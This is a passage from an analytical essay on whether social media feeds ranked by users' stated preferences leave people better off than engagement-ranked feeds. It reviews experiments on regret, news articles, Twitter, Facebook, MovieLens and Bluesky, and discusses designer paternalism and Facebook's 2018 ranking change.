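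Ahmed and colleagues found that people who answered later within the first hour reported neither more nor less regret than those who answered sooner. But they compared different sessions and dropped answers that came after an hour. Asking the same person about the same session twice, once at the time and once the next morning, would be a better test of whether regret changes over time.

People may also report the regrets they think they should have. A participant going through her screenshots with a researcher may find it easier to say she regrets half an hour of celebrity videos than half an hour of news. The experiment with limits is less open to this problem, because keeping a limit for weeks means giving something up. The amounts students put on leaving TikTok are also less open to it, because the experiment gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

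Regret is also a poor guide to whether something was worth reading. The woman who read about flooding in her hometown might wish that evening that she hadn't, because it upset her, and still think she ought to know. Ahmed and colleagues asked people how meaningful each session was and how much they regretted it. The correlation was only −0.18, so regret accounted for about 3% of the variation in meaningfulness. A feed that simply avoided regret could hide important but distressing news.

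People can regret a viewing session without regretting any video in it. Suppose a man means to watch ten two-minute videos before bed and watches thirty. He may enjoy every one and say truthfully that each was worth two minutes, but still regret losing forty minutes of sleep, which no single video caused. A survey about individual videos would miss this regret, and a platform that applied his bad rating of the session to all thirty videos would demote videos he liked.

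None of these studies can detect regret about things people never saw. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people regret actions more than inactions in the short term, but that this reverses in the long term. A user might wish she had kept up with an old friend whose posts the ranking hid. But she can't rate a post that never appeared, so these studies are better at finding bad recommendations than missed ones.

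### Which regrets a new ranking could reduce

| What the person regrets | Could a change of ranking help? |
|---|---|
| Reading dull recommendations or hostile comments | Yes, by showing fewer of them |
| Staying longer than she meant to | Partly, by showing fewer items that are hard to leave, but a limit or a break is more direct |
| Losing sleep or putting off work | Only slightly, since even excellent videos would take the same time |
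| Opening the app without a reason | Hardly, because she does this before the ranking has chosen anything |
| Using an app only because everyone else does | Not by much, since leaving alone would still cost her contact with others |

Better ranking could increase some of these regrets. If the man who watched thirty videos got better ones, he might watch forty and be more likely to be tired in the morning, even though he would be less likely to call any of them a waste of time.

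A platform that learns from regret also has to separate regret about a video from regret about when it was watched. Suppose that 10% of viewers regret a comedy clip during the day and 30% regret it at night, compared with 15% and 40% for a documentary. People regret the comedy less at both times. But if 80% of the comedy's views are at night and only 20% of the documentary's are, the overall figures are 26% for the comedy and 20% for the documentary. A system trained on those totals would demote the comedy because people mostly watch it at night. To avoid this, the platform would have to compare videos shown at the same time of day to people who had opened the app for similar reasons.

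## Whether feeds built on stated preferences leave users better off

People who regret some of what an engagement-ranked feed shows them might regret a different feed just as much. To find out, researchers have to base recommendations on what people say they want and then see how those people fare.

### One article, chosen two ways

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested ideal preferences directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later, and answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

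The researchers then set aside ten articles with large gaps between the two answers. For each, they trained one model to predict the "actually" rating and another to predict the "ideally" rating. Both models used only a person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42 articles.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and the system recommended each of them one of the ten articles. Depending on their group, they got the article with the highest predicted "actually" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideally" rating, or a random one. Participants judged the recommendation and then chose whether to read it or an article drawn at random from the ten. They all had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who found it appealing.

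The two models picked the same article for many people, so Khambatta and colleagues compared only the 2,504 participants for whom the picks differed. The "ideally" model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, and the "actually" model was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome (on a seven-point scale unless marked) | "Actually" article | "Ideally" article |
|---|---|---|
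| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the "ideally" article less but thought it did them more good. The result that matters most to companies, whether people wanted to use the service again, is the weakest. The averages differ by 0.18 points, and both are below the middle of the scale. The amounts people said they would pay were hypothetical.

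Among participants who turned down the recommended article but had to read it anyway, those given the "ideally" article were 0.27 points more willing to read similar articles in future than those given the "actually" article. There was no such difference among participants who had chosen the recommended article. Some people may underrate the articles they would ideally read until they try one, though the researchers hadn't predicted this result.

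### What the experiment leaves open

The 40% figure is worse for ideal preferences than it first appears, because the alternative was a random article from the same ten. Of the people offered their supposedly ideal article, 60% preferred a random one.

Compulsory reading also overstates the advantage of the "ideally" articles, because people who scroll past an article get nothing from it. As a rough illustration, if the lowest point on the scale counts as no benefit and people who decline an article gain nothing, an "ideally" recommendation produces 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of feeling better off. An "actually" recommendation produces almost as much, 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. On time well spent, the "actually" recommendation scores higher, 1.49 to 1.30. Survey scales don't really support this kind of multiplication, and someone who skips one post in a feed reads another. But the average gain from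 each recommendation would still be less than the full 0.71 points.

Both models learned from survey ratings, and an answer to "how much do you actually want to read this?" is itself a stated preference, so neither group received engagement-based recommendations. The "actually" model was also rather poor at predicting what people actually wanted to read. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the original 898 people, the two picks differed for about half of them. For these people, the "actually" pick scored only 4 points out of 100 higher than the other pick on the "actually" rating, while the "ideally" pick scored 15 points higher on the "ideally" rating. A platform with years of viewing records would be much better at finding what tempts people. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, which would presumably include larger losses of clicks and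 enjoyment.

Another weakness is that the main outcome, whether users say they are better off, resembles the stated preferences that the feed is optimized for. A woman who says she would ideally read about personal finance probably believes that reading about it is good for her. If researchers ask her a few minutes later whether the article made her better off, she is likely to say yes for the same reason. The researchers didn't contact participants again to find out whether they had, for example, saved any money or remembered the advice.

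The experiment also tested articles individually. Users who welcome one piece on personal finance in a week of gossip may not welcome a tenth. Because the researchers chose articles with large gaps between the two ratings, the models' recommendations probably differed more often than they would on an ordinary mix of recipes, football and friends' news.

Personalisation added little. Recommending the article with the highest average "ideally" rating to all 898 people would have scored 65 out of 100, compared with 68 for the personalised picks. People's ideals for these ten articles were so similar that most of the benefit didn't require learning about individuals.

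### Rating a Twitter timeline tweet by tweet

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* comes closer to a real feed. Smitha Milli and five colleagues ran this audit in February 2023 and published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each of 806 American users' personalised timelines before the users could see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

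Users rated the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 SD, but rated the political tweets it had chosen 0.18 SD lower. The difference for political tweets is about 0.065 points on the original scale, equivalent to users answering "indifferent" instead of "yes" for six or seven political tweets in every hundred.

These results support neither side very well. The average score was about 0.5 in both timelines, which is possible only if people said "yes" to at least half of the tweets, so Twitter's algorithm was not filling timelines with tweets people didn't want. But it scored hardly better than sorting by time, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that it made people spend longer on the service.

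The researchers then used the answers to simulate a stated-preference timeline. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they took the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random. The average score rose to 0.89, but this was bound to happen because the same answers both chose the tweets and graded them. Participants' other answers are more informative. This table compares each ranking with the newest-first timeline:

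| Measure | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by users' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.11 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD | +0.44 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD | +0.05 SD |

Ranking by users' answers produced a happier and much less angry timeline than Twitter's, though still a slightly angrier one than sorting by time.

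### Whose hostility disappeared

The fall in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Tweets from the reader's own side attacking the other made up about the same share of political tweets in both timelines, 34% in Twitter's and 33% in the simulated one. The two timelines also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about their political opponents.

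Milli and her colleagues also tried a variant that took half a point off any hostile tweet. Unequal scores normally differ by at least one point, so the penalty only changed the order of tweets that would otherwise have tied. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above a polite one she was indifferent to. Attacks on the user's opponents fell to 17% of political tweets, and the average score stayed at 0.90.

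This improvement barely compromised users' stated preferences because so many tweets were tied. If a user wants twelve of her twenty tweets and four of the twelve attack her opponents, random tie-breaking puts 3.3 attacks on average in her ten-tweet feed. The variant shows her the eight polite tweets and only two attacks. If she wants exactly ten, both versions show her all the attacks she wants. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets would have far more ties. But if it asked for ratings on a 100-point scale, ties would be rare, and reducing hostility would mean overruling some of users' answers.

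The small pool also makes it hard to say how much people prefer their own side. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half the tweets in it, so a reader who would have welcomed a civil argument from an opponent may not have had one to choose. Kim and colleagues found that the feeds their interviewees built contained about as much material from across the political divide as the engagement-ranked feed did. Those interviewees said they wanted diverse views, but they were choosing for fictional users, and 30% were political independents.

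More than three-quarters of the audit's participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the algorithm has changed since 2023. 404 Media's report on the Stanford survey of X users suggests that both facts matter. In the survey, X still put engagement first and showed more ragebait to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Race on Facebook and party on Twitter

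*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary evidence from Facebook. It theorises that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly, so an algorithm that learns from quick choices will also favour that group.

In an initial laboratory test, people chose films recommended by strangers whose names signalled race and gender. With plenty of time, 981 participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. With a clock counting down in milliseconds, the figure was 3.1 points. A repeat with 753 white men found no significant preference in either condition, so the laboratory evidence is mixed.

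The researchers then audited Facebook. During video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated friends' posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while interviewers recorded each post's position and the poster's apparent race. When users wanted two posts equally, Facebook placed the one from a friend of their own race 1.19 positions higher on average. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 positions. They found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, whom users said they chose more carefully.

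For 104 of the American users, Agan and colleagues also recorded recent activity:

| Set of ten posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| The ten the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ten the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

A feed ranked by users' ratings would therefore show slightly more posts from friends of other races, a change of about one post in seventeen. Nobody built that feed or tested it on users. People might also have given polite ratings because an interviewer was listening, though none of the 50 participants the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race.

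So ranking by stated preferences seems to reduce favouritism towards people's own race and increase favouritism towards their own party. Both can be true if behaviour departs from stated preferences in opposite directions. In a hurry, a white user may scroll past a Black friend's holiday photos that she would have liked to see. On Twitter, she may reply furiously to an opponent whose tweets she would rather not see. Some invented scores show what follows:

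| | Stated value of own group's posts | Stated value of other group's posts | Effect of quick behaviour on other group's posts | Engagement scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends, by race | 5 | 5 | −1 | 5 and 4 |
| Political tweets, by party | 5 | 3 | +1 | 5 and 4 |

Engagement ranking favours the user's own group by one point on both Facebook and Twitter. Ranking by stated value removes this gap on Facebook but doubles it to two points on Twitter.

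The Twitter audit similarly suggests that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. This is plausible because a tweet's politics are part of its content, whereas a friend's race doesn't affect whether her photos are worth seeing. Facebook users had also chosen these friends, while a hostile tweet may come from a stranger. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same users about both race and party on one service.

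Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms ask a small sample of users for ratings, learn which kinds of posts people neglect when they act quickly, and adjust everyone's ranking to correct for this. In the invented example, the correction would raise posts by friends of other races and lower posts by political opponents, so a platform that adopted it to bring people together would succeed across racial lines but fail across political ones.

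### A month on MovieLens

The studies so far asked people about individual posts or articles. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) changed the recommendations on MovieLens, a working film information site, and tracked what users did for a month. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders. One ranked films by the star rating the user was predicted to give, a form of stated preference. Another ranked them by the predicted chance that the user would take a positive action, such as clicking for details, adding the film to a wishlist or giving it at least four stars.

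| | Ranked by predicted rating | Ranked by predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| Front page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of pages with further films | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 (not a significant difference) |

A negative action was a rating of 3.5 stars or less, or a click on "not interested". Ranking by action doubled the number of positive actions and more than doubled the number of negative ones. Users also browsed many more pages. Zhao and colleagues found that people who browsed more pages tended to be less satisfied, so some of the extra activity may have been a search for something better.

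Yet satisfaction was no lower under action ranking, and users visited the site about as often under both. The survey is weak evidence that the two recommenders were equally good, because only about 60 people per recommender answered each question. The researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of half a standard deviation or more.

A recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions had as many front page views as action ranking (14.1), without a significant increase in further browsing (48.4 pages). Another recommender learned from whether users came back within a week, which is close to what defenders of retention recommend. It didn't bring people back more often, and its average satisfaction was the lowest of the six at 2.62, though not significantly lower than the rating-based recommender's. Zhao and colleagues think their model of return visits may have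 been too simple.

MovieLens is a favourable place to test stated preferences because its members come largely to rate films. But they watch the films elsewhere, so the experiment can't show whether anyone had a better evening. A star rating also measures how good someone found a film or expects it to be, which isn't the same as wanting to watch it tonight. For example, the owner of the *Lawrence of Arabia* DVD might have given the film five stars and still not wanted to watch it on a given night.

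### Recent and longer trials

*Compass* reports a ten-day trial on YouTube Shorts with 15 people, all of whom could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. One group also received occasional prompts while watching, and the software kept adjusting their feeds automatically. The other group had to remember to update their preferences and start each adjustment themselves, which they rarely did. Videos that people wanted made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of watch time in the first group, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the second.

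On these averages, people with the automatic adjustments watched each wanted video for nearly one and a half times as long as each of the others. This is the more interesting result because it suggests that they didn't ask for worthy videos only to look good. If they had, they would have skipped them. Fifteen people are too few to settle the matter, and the novelty might wear off after ten days.

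Asking people what they want can also change how they judge the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from an interview with each user. Users approved of 56% of the posts in these feeds, compared with 50% in the baseline feed, and disapproved of 22%, compared with 28%. But the interview seems to have made them more exacting, because they had just worked out what they wanted. A feed could therefore improve and still get lower ratings, if the interview raised users' standards by more than the feed improved.

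Outside researchers have run much longer trials. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) covers 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, most of whom saw re-ranked feeds for up to six months while a control group kept the usual ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, who answered weekly surveys. Both trials tested rankings that researchers designed to improve public conversation, not rankings built on each user's stated preferences.

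### What a decisive trial would measure

Researchers have used several meanings of "better off", and each measure could rise without the user's life improving:

| Study | What counted as better | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | Feeling better off just after one article | She feels virtuous about advice she never uses |
| The Twitter audit | Wanting to be shown similar tweets | She likes hearing her opponents insulted |
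| Zhao and colleagues | Satisfaction with the recommendations | She never watches the films |
| *Compass* | A feed that matches what she asked for | She asked for the wrong things |

A decisive trial would need to measure something other than what the ranking model predicts. If the model predicts what people would ideally see, researchers could ask people about regret in the evening and check whether they had slept and worked as they had planned that morning, instead of asking whether the feed was ideal.

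Researchers could also ask each user to name the smallest payment she would accept to go back to the old feed for a month. They would draw an amount at random and, if it was at least as high as her figure, pay her that amount and switch her back. She would have no reason to exaggerate, because her answer would affect whether she switched but not how much she was paid for switching. This would be better evidence than the hypothetical subscription prices in the news article experiment.

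Because survey questions can change people's standards, one comparison group should answer the same surveys but keep the engagement-ranked feed. Each group's feed must also use a separately trained model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. In a trial of stated preferences, one group's reactions could likewise alter the other group's feed if data from both groups trained the same model.

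Detecting an effect on well-being would require a large trial. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their phone use by nearly an hour a day, and these people's well-being improved by only 0.09 standard deviations (SD). Reordering a feed may well do less. A trial needs about 16/d² people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d SD at the usual 5% level, or about 6,300 per group for an effect of 0.05 SD and 39,000 for 0.02 SD. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* divided its users among five rankings and a control group, which would make 0.09 SD about the smallest difference it could reliably detect between one ranking and the control. Measuring everyone's well-being beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, but a trial of this size would still be much easier with a platform's help.

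The trial would also have to run for months, because habits take time to fade and users may like worthy articles less after a month of them. Even a long trial would miss any change in what people post if it changed the feed only for scattered individuals. If a ranking stopped rewarding angry tweets, people might write fewer of them, and everyone's feed would change. Researchers would have to switch whole communities to the new feed at once to measure that effect.

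The most telling result would be that people opened the new feed less often than the old one but demanded more money to give it up. That would mean they had been spending time on the old feed that they didn't value. If they praised the new feed in every survey but would return to the old one for a dollar, their stated ideals were probably things they liked to say about themselves.

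## Whether designers follow users' ideals or their own

Few users answer surveys, so a designer who wants to build a feed around users' ideals has to guess what most of those ideals are. Economists have studied how people make such guesses when they control a stranger's options.

### Choosing for a stranger

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people in Cologne control over what a future participant could choose. They called the first group choice architects and the second choosers. Each architect saw menus of three options, such as this one:

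| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €9 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

The architects decided which options to offer and had to offer at least one. Their own pay didn't depend on the decision. They could also send the chooser a message or click a button to advise against an option, so they didn't have to remove an option just to express an opinion.

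Even so, they removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. In about two-thirds of the cases where they removed something, they said the chooser was better off with the smaller menu. "I wanted to protect him from himself," one explained. About 38% of them never removed anything, including one who wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

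A designer may decide what is good for other people by assuming that they share her weaknesses or her ideals. For example, an engineer who watches celebrity gossip every night and wishes she didn't may keep it out of other people's feeds because she assumes they have the same weakness. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism. A colleague who seldom watches gossip may also keep it out because he assumes that others share his ideals, or should, which they call ideals-projective paternalism.

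The patience of a person's choices can be modeled as how patient she would ideally be minus how far she falls short. Someone who chooses patiently for herself probably has a high ideal and a small shortfall. Patient choice architects should therefore restrict others less if they project their own mistakes onto them, because they expect others' shortfalls to be small too, and more if they project their own ideals.

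Ambuehl and colleagues measured the architects' own patience online three to six days before the main session. Among architects who ever removed an option, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5. This fits the idea that architects project their own ideals onto choosers. When every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser, those who had never removed anything projected their own patience about as much as the others did, so they had similar opinions about what was good for a stranger but had not enforced them.

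The architects also expected choosers to resemble them. The least patient architects predicted that unrestricted choosers would take about €1.30 more today than the most patient architects predicted. Patient architects therefore set strict limits without realising how many people these would affect. Among those who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how restrictive their limits were, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

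Architects let an impatient chooser take 31 cents less today, on average, if he said he often regretted his decisions than if he said he was happy with them. But the architect's own patience mattered about twice as much. Across all architects, including those who never intervened, the limit was 61 cents lower for the most patient architects than for the least patient. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different menus.

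Designers often cite temptation to justify overriding users' behaviour. In some rounds, the researchers delayed every payment by a week, which removed the temptation of immediate money. Architects who wanted only to protect choosers from temptation should have relaxed their limits in these rounds. They didn't, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself. A similar check would work for a designer who removes gossip because people watch it on impulse. If a user asks on Sunday for gossip on Thursday, the designer has no reason to refuse unless she disapproves of gossip.

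Feed designers have advantages these architects lacked, including thousands of survey answers and the ability to test a change before launching it. Still, they may not notice when their own ideals influence the questions and weights they choose. Projection also extends beyond small sums of money. In the same study, people who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

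### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its feed to encourage "more meaningful social interactions". He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the service, according to DW's *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed* (2018). One of his reasons, according to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021), was research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being. Facebook was therefore openly choosing a goal for its users' good.

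Facebook then needed something it could measure. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends over brands* quotes Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, as saying the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends. Benton Institute's *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* gives as examples a photo of a dog and a status update that many friends had liked or commented on. Facebook thus treated likes and comments, which are forms of engagement, as signs that a post was meaningful.

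Suppose 100 people see a cousin's wedding photo and leave 3 comments, while another 100 see a quarrel about race and leave 10. If the commenters find 80% of the comments on the photo meaningful but only 10% of those on the quarrel, the photo produces 2.4 meaningful comments and the quarrel produces 1, but a feed that ranks posts by total comments still puts the quarrel first.

Something like this seems to have happened. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal documents quoting an email from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed. Peretti described a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people, and Peretti blamed the 2018 change.

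Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it brought comments and reactions, according to Political Wire's *Memos show how Facebook rewarded outrage and toxicity* (2021). Staff warned that the 2018 changes to the ranking algorithm were making Facebook "an angrier place". Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported that the company defended the changes and pointed to the long history of partisan divisions. Old divisions may well explain much of the anger, and the memos don't establish how much the ranking caused. But the company's reply doesn't explain why publishers would change what they posted after the ranking changed.

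Zuckerberg's ideal of more contact with friends may have been close to many users' own. But the actions Facebook used to measure that contact led to an angrier feed, which was not what Facebook had announced and presumably not what most users wanted. A feed can therefore fail to follow users' ideals even if its designers share them.

A 2018 presentation by Facebook researchers warned that the company's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. According to a report described in NDTV's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness*, executives shelved this research partly because they thought it too paternalistic. Facebook disputed this account. If the report was right, executives were more worried about paternalism when the proposal was to make the feed less divisive than in the other case, when the company was willing to change the feed for users' well-being.

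### Five feeds that researchers designed

Designers also chose the goals of the rankings in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Stray's team invited researchers to propose rankings that might improve public life, and academic judges assessed the entries. Three of the five rankings came from this contest. The team chose the other two, which used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Jigsaw partly funded them.

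Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen items in their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds to the researchers' server. The server reordered, added or removed items, or left the feed unchanged for the control group. All 9,386 participants kept the extension for at least a week. The six-month study included the 2024 US election, although some rankings didn't start until October.

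This table compares each ranking with the platforms' usual rankings, in standard deviations (SD). Polarisation is the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other party. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
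| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
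| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The designers made some progress towards their goal. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, or about two and a half years of its long-run growth, though this part of the index was not statistically significant by itself. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. They also trusted other people in general a little more. Well-being changed by −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03), so any effect on it was very small.

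Total time on the three services fell by about 11 seconds a day, which was not significant at the 5% level. The paper reports that time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X may be overstated, because the supplement gives almost identical time figures for all five rankings combined and for the two Jigsaw rankings combined, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, and the simple average of the five separate results is a rise of only 0.13 minutes.

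### Why users' experience got worse

Reported experience fell slightly. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a redesigned feed would report a worse experience than a random person with the usual feed about 51% of the time. The drop was larger among Democrats (0.050 SD) than among everyone else (0.015 SD).

The index combines four questions about whether, in the past two weeks, a person made a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, came across something that affected her negatively, or saw something bad for the world. Someone who sees more reports about a war may answer yes to the last question and still be glad she read them.

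Stray's team doesn't know why the news and stereotype rankings did worst, but suggests that bad news can upset people and that posts contradicting their assumptions can be unpleasant. It also suggests that the new posts may have replaced ones that users valued from accounts they followed. Losing those posts could explain the result for Challenging Stereotypes, but Add News removed nothing, and Diverse Approval replaced political posts and hardly affected reported experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no proper cycle of testing the rankings on users. That was true of all five rankings, so it doesn't explain by itself why two did worse.

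Challenging Stereotypes personalized feeds without following users' wishes. It used each participant's survey answers about politics to find posts she would probably disagree with from sources she would usually agree with, and posts she would agree with from sources she usually wouldn't. It also excluded posts that a language model scored as too frivolous or pessimistic. Team members set the cut-offs after labelling examples themselves, so users who enjoy frivolous posts had no say in them.

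These feeds do have a justification that doesn't depend on users' ideals. Hostility between parties can harm people who never open the app, so a designer may try to reduce it for their sake, much as a city limits exhaust fumes regardless of what drivers prefer. This isn't paternalism, because the purpose isn't to improve the user's own life. But a designer who relies on this argument shouldn't also claim to be giving each user what she wants. Some participants might have accepted a slightly worse experience in return for less hostility, but the experiment didn't include a question about this.

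### Reducing hostility on X and Bluesky

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower in people's feeds, without X's involvement. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had shrunk by 2.1 points, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Together, the two experiments make it more likely that reordering feeds affects how people see their opponents.

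When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what Twitter users said they wanted to see, attacks on the users' political opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's own ranking. A designer who pushes down every hostile post will therefore overrule some users' stated preferences, perhaps for a good reason.

In the eight-week Bluesky experiment, William Brady's team found less conflict between the designers' goal and users' enjoyment. The team assigned each of the 2,000 users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. An engagement feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, a chronological feed showed the newest first, and a modified feed reduced the influence of extreme users. After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom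 Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Northwestern University reports that people with the modified feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

A likely reason is that the most active users influence engagement rankings the most. If 5 people react to angry posts 20 times each and 95 people react to friendlier posts once each, the angry posts rank higher, with 100 reactions to 95, though only 5% of people reacted to them. In Brady's study, hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts, so the third feed may have been closer to what most of them wanted.

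Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". But according to Northwestern's description, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which are decisions about content. Giving quiet users more influence relative to loud ones is also a value judgement, though many people would support it.

Enjoyment may have held up better in this experiment than reported experience did in the Challenge because the comparison was easier. Brady's team built their own engagement feed, whereas Stray's team competed with rankings that large companies had refined for years. The questions also differed, and someone can enjoy a service overall but still remember a post from the past two weeks that upset them. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The news article experiment also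 showed that enjoyment is not the same as an ideal.

### How to tell service from substitution

A platform could find out whether its users would adopt a designer's goal by giving them a week with each feed, explaining what each one does, and asking which they want to keep. For Add News, a fair explanation would be that it adds reports from reliable sources, and that people who had it felt slightly less hostile to the other party but reported slightly worse experiences. Users who still chose it would have adopted the designer's goal. Several of the Challenge's organisers later built MySky, whose sliders offer some of this choice.

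Explaining a feed's purpose may influence whether users choose it, because few people like to reject a feed described as constructive. The platform should therefore let a second group try the feed and choose without an explanation. If, for example, 70% of the first group pick the new feed but only 45% of the second group do, many people like the idea of the feed more than the feed itself. Designers should report both figures, because giving only the 70% hides part of the result.

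A platform can test how much its feed depends on the designer's question by changing the wording of the survey. Suppose it asks some users what was worth their time and others what they would ideally see, trains a separate model on each set of answers, and uses each model to build a ten-post feed for every user from the same pool. Some of the difference between the two feeds will be noise, which the platform can measure by training two models on separate answers to the same question. If those models agree on eight posts out of ten, agreement on seven across the two wordings would suggest that the wording matters little, while agreement on three would mean that the choice of question determines most of the feed. Meta's question about whether users expect to come back might produce a feed quite unlike one based on their ideals.

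People may give respectable answers to every version, so high agreement would not prove that the answers are sincere. Nor does low agreement prove that the designer is imposing anything, since the questions measure different things and users may have no settled ideal. But if agreement is low, the designer can't claim that the users' answers left her no choice.

Users' later opinions are also useful, as long as the platform again starts people at random on the old or the new feed to allow for the pull of the default. After a month, everyone would try the other feed and then say which they want. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

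| | Started on the new feed, chose the new feed | Started on the old feed, chose the new feed | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 70% | 30% | People mostly keep the feed they started with |
| Result B | 70% | 60% | Most people prefer the new feed wherever they start |

If the platform surveyed only people who had started on the new feed, it would find 70% support in both cases. It should also repeat the question some weeks later and at different times of day, so that the answers come from both rested and tired users.

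A feed can pass all of these checks on average and still impose one ideal on people who don't share it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 users would ideally see more news and 20 would ideally see more comedy. One designer gives everybody more news. Another predicts each person's ideal and is right 85% of the time in both groups:

| | Right for people who want news | Right for people who want comedy | Right overall |
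|---|---|---|---|
| More news for everybody | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| A prediction for each person | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85% |

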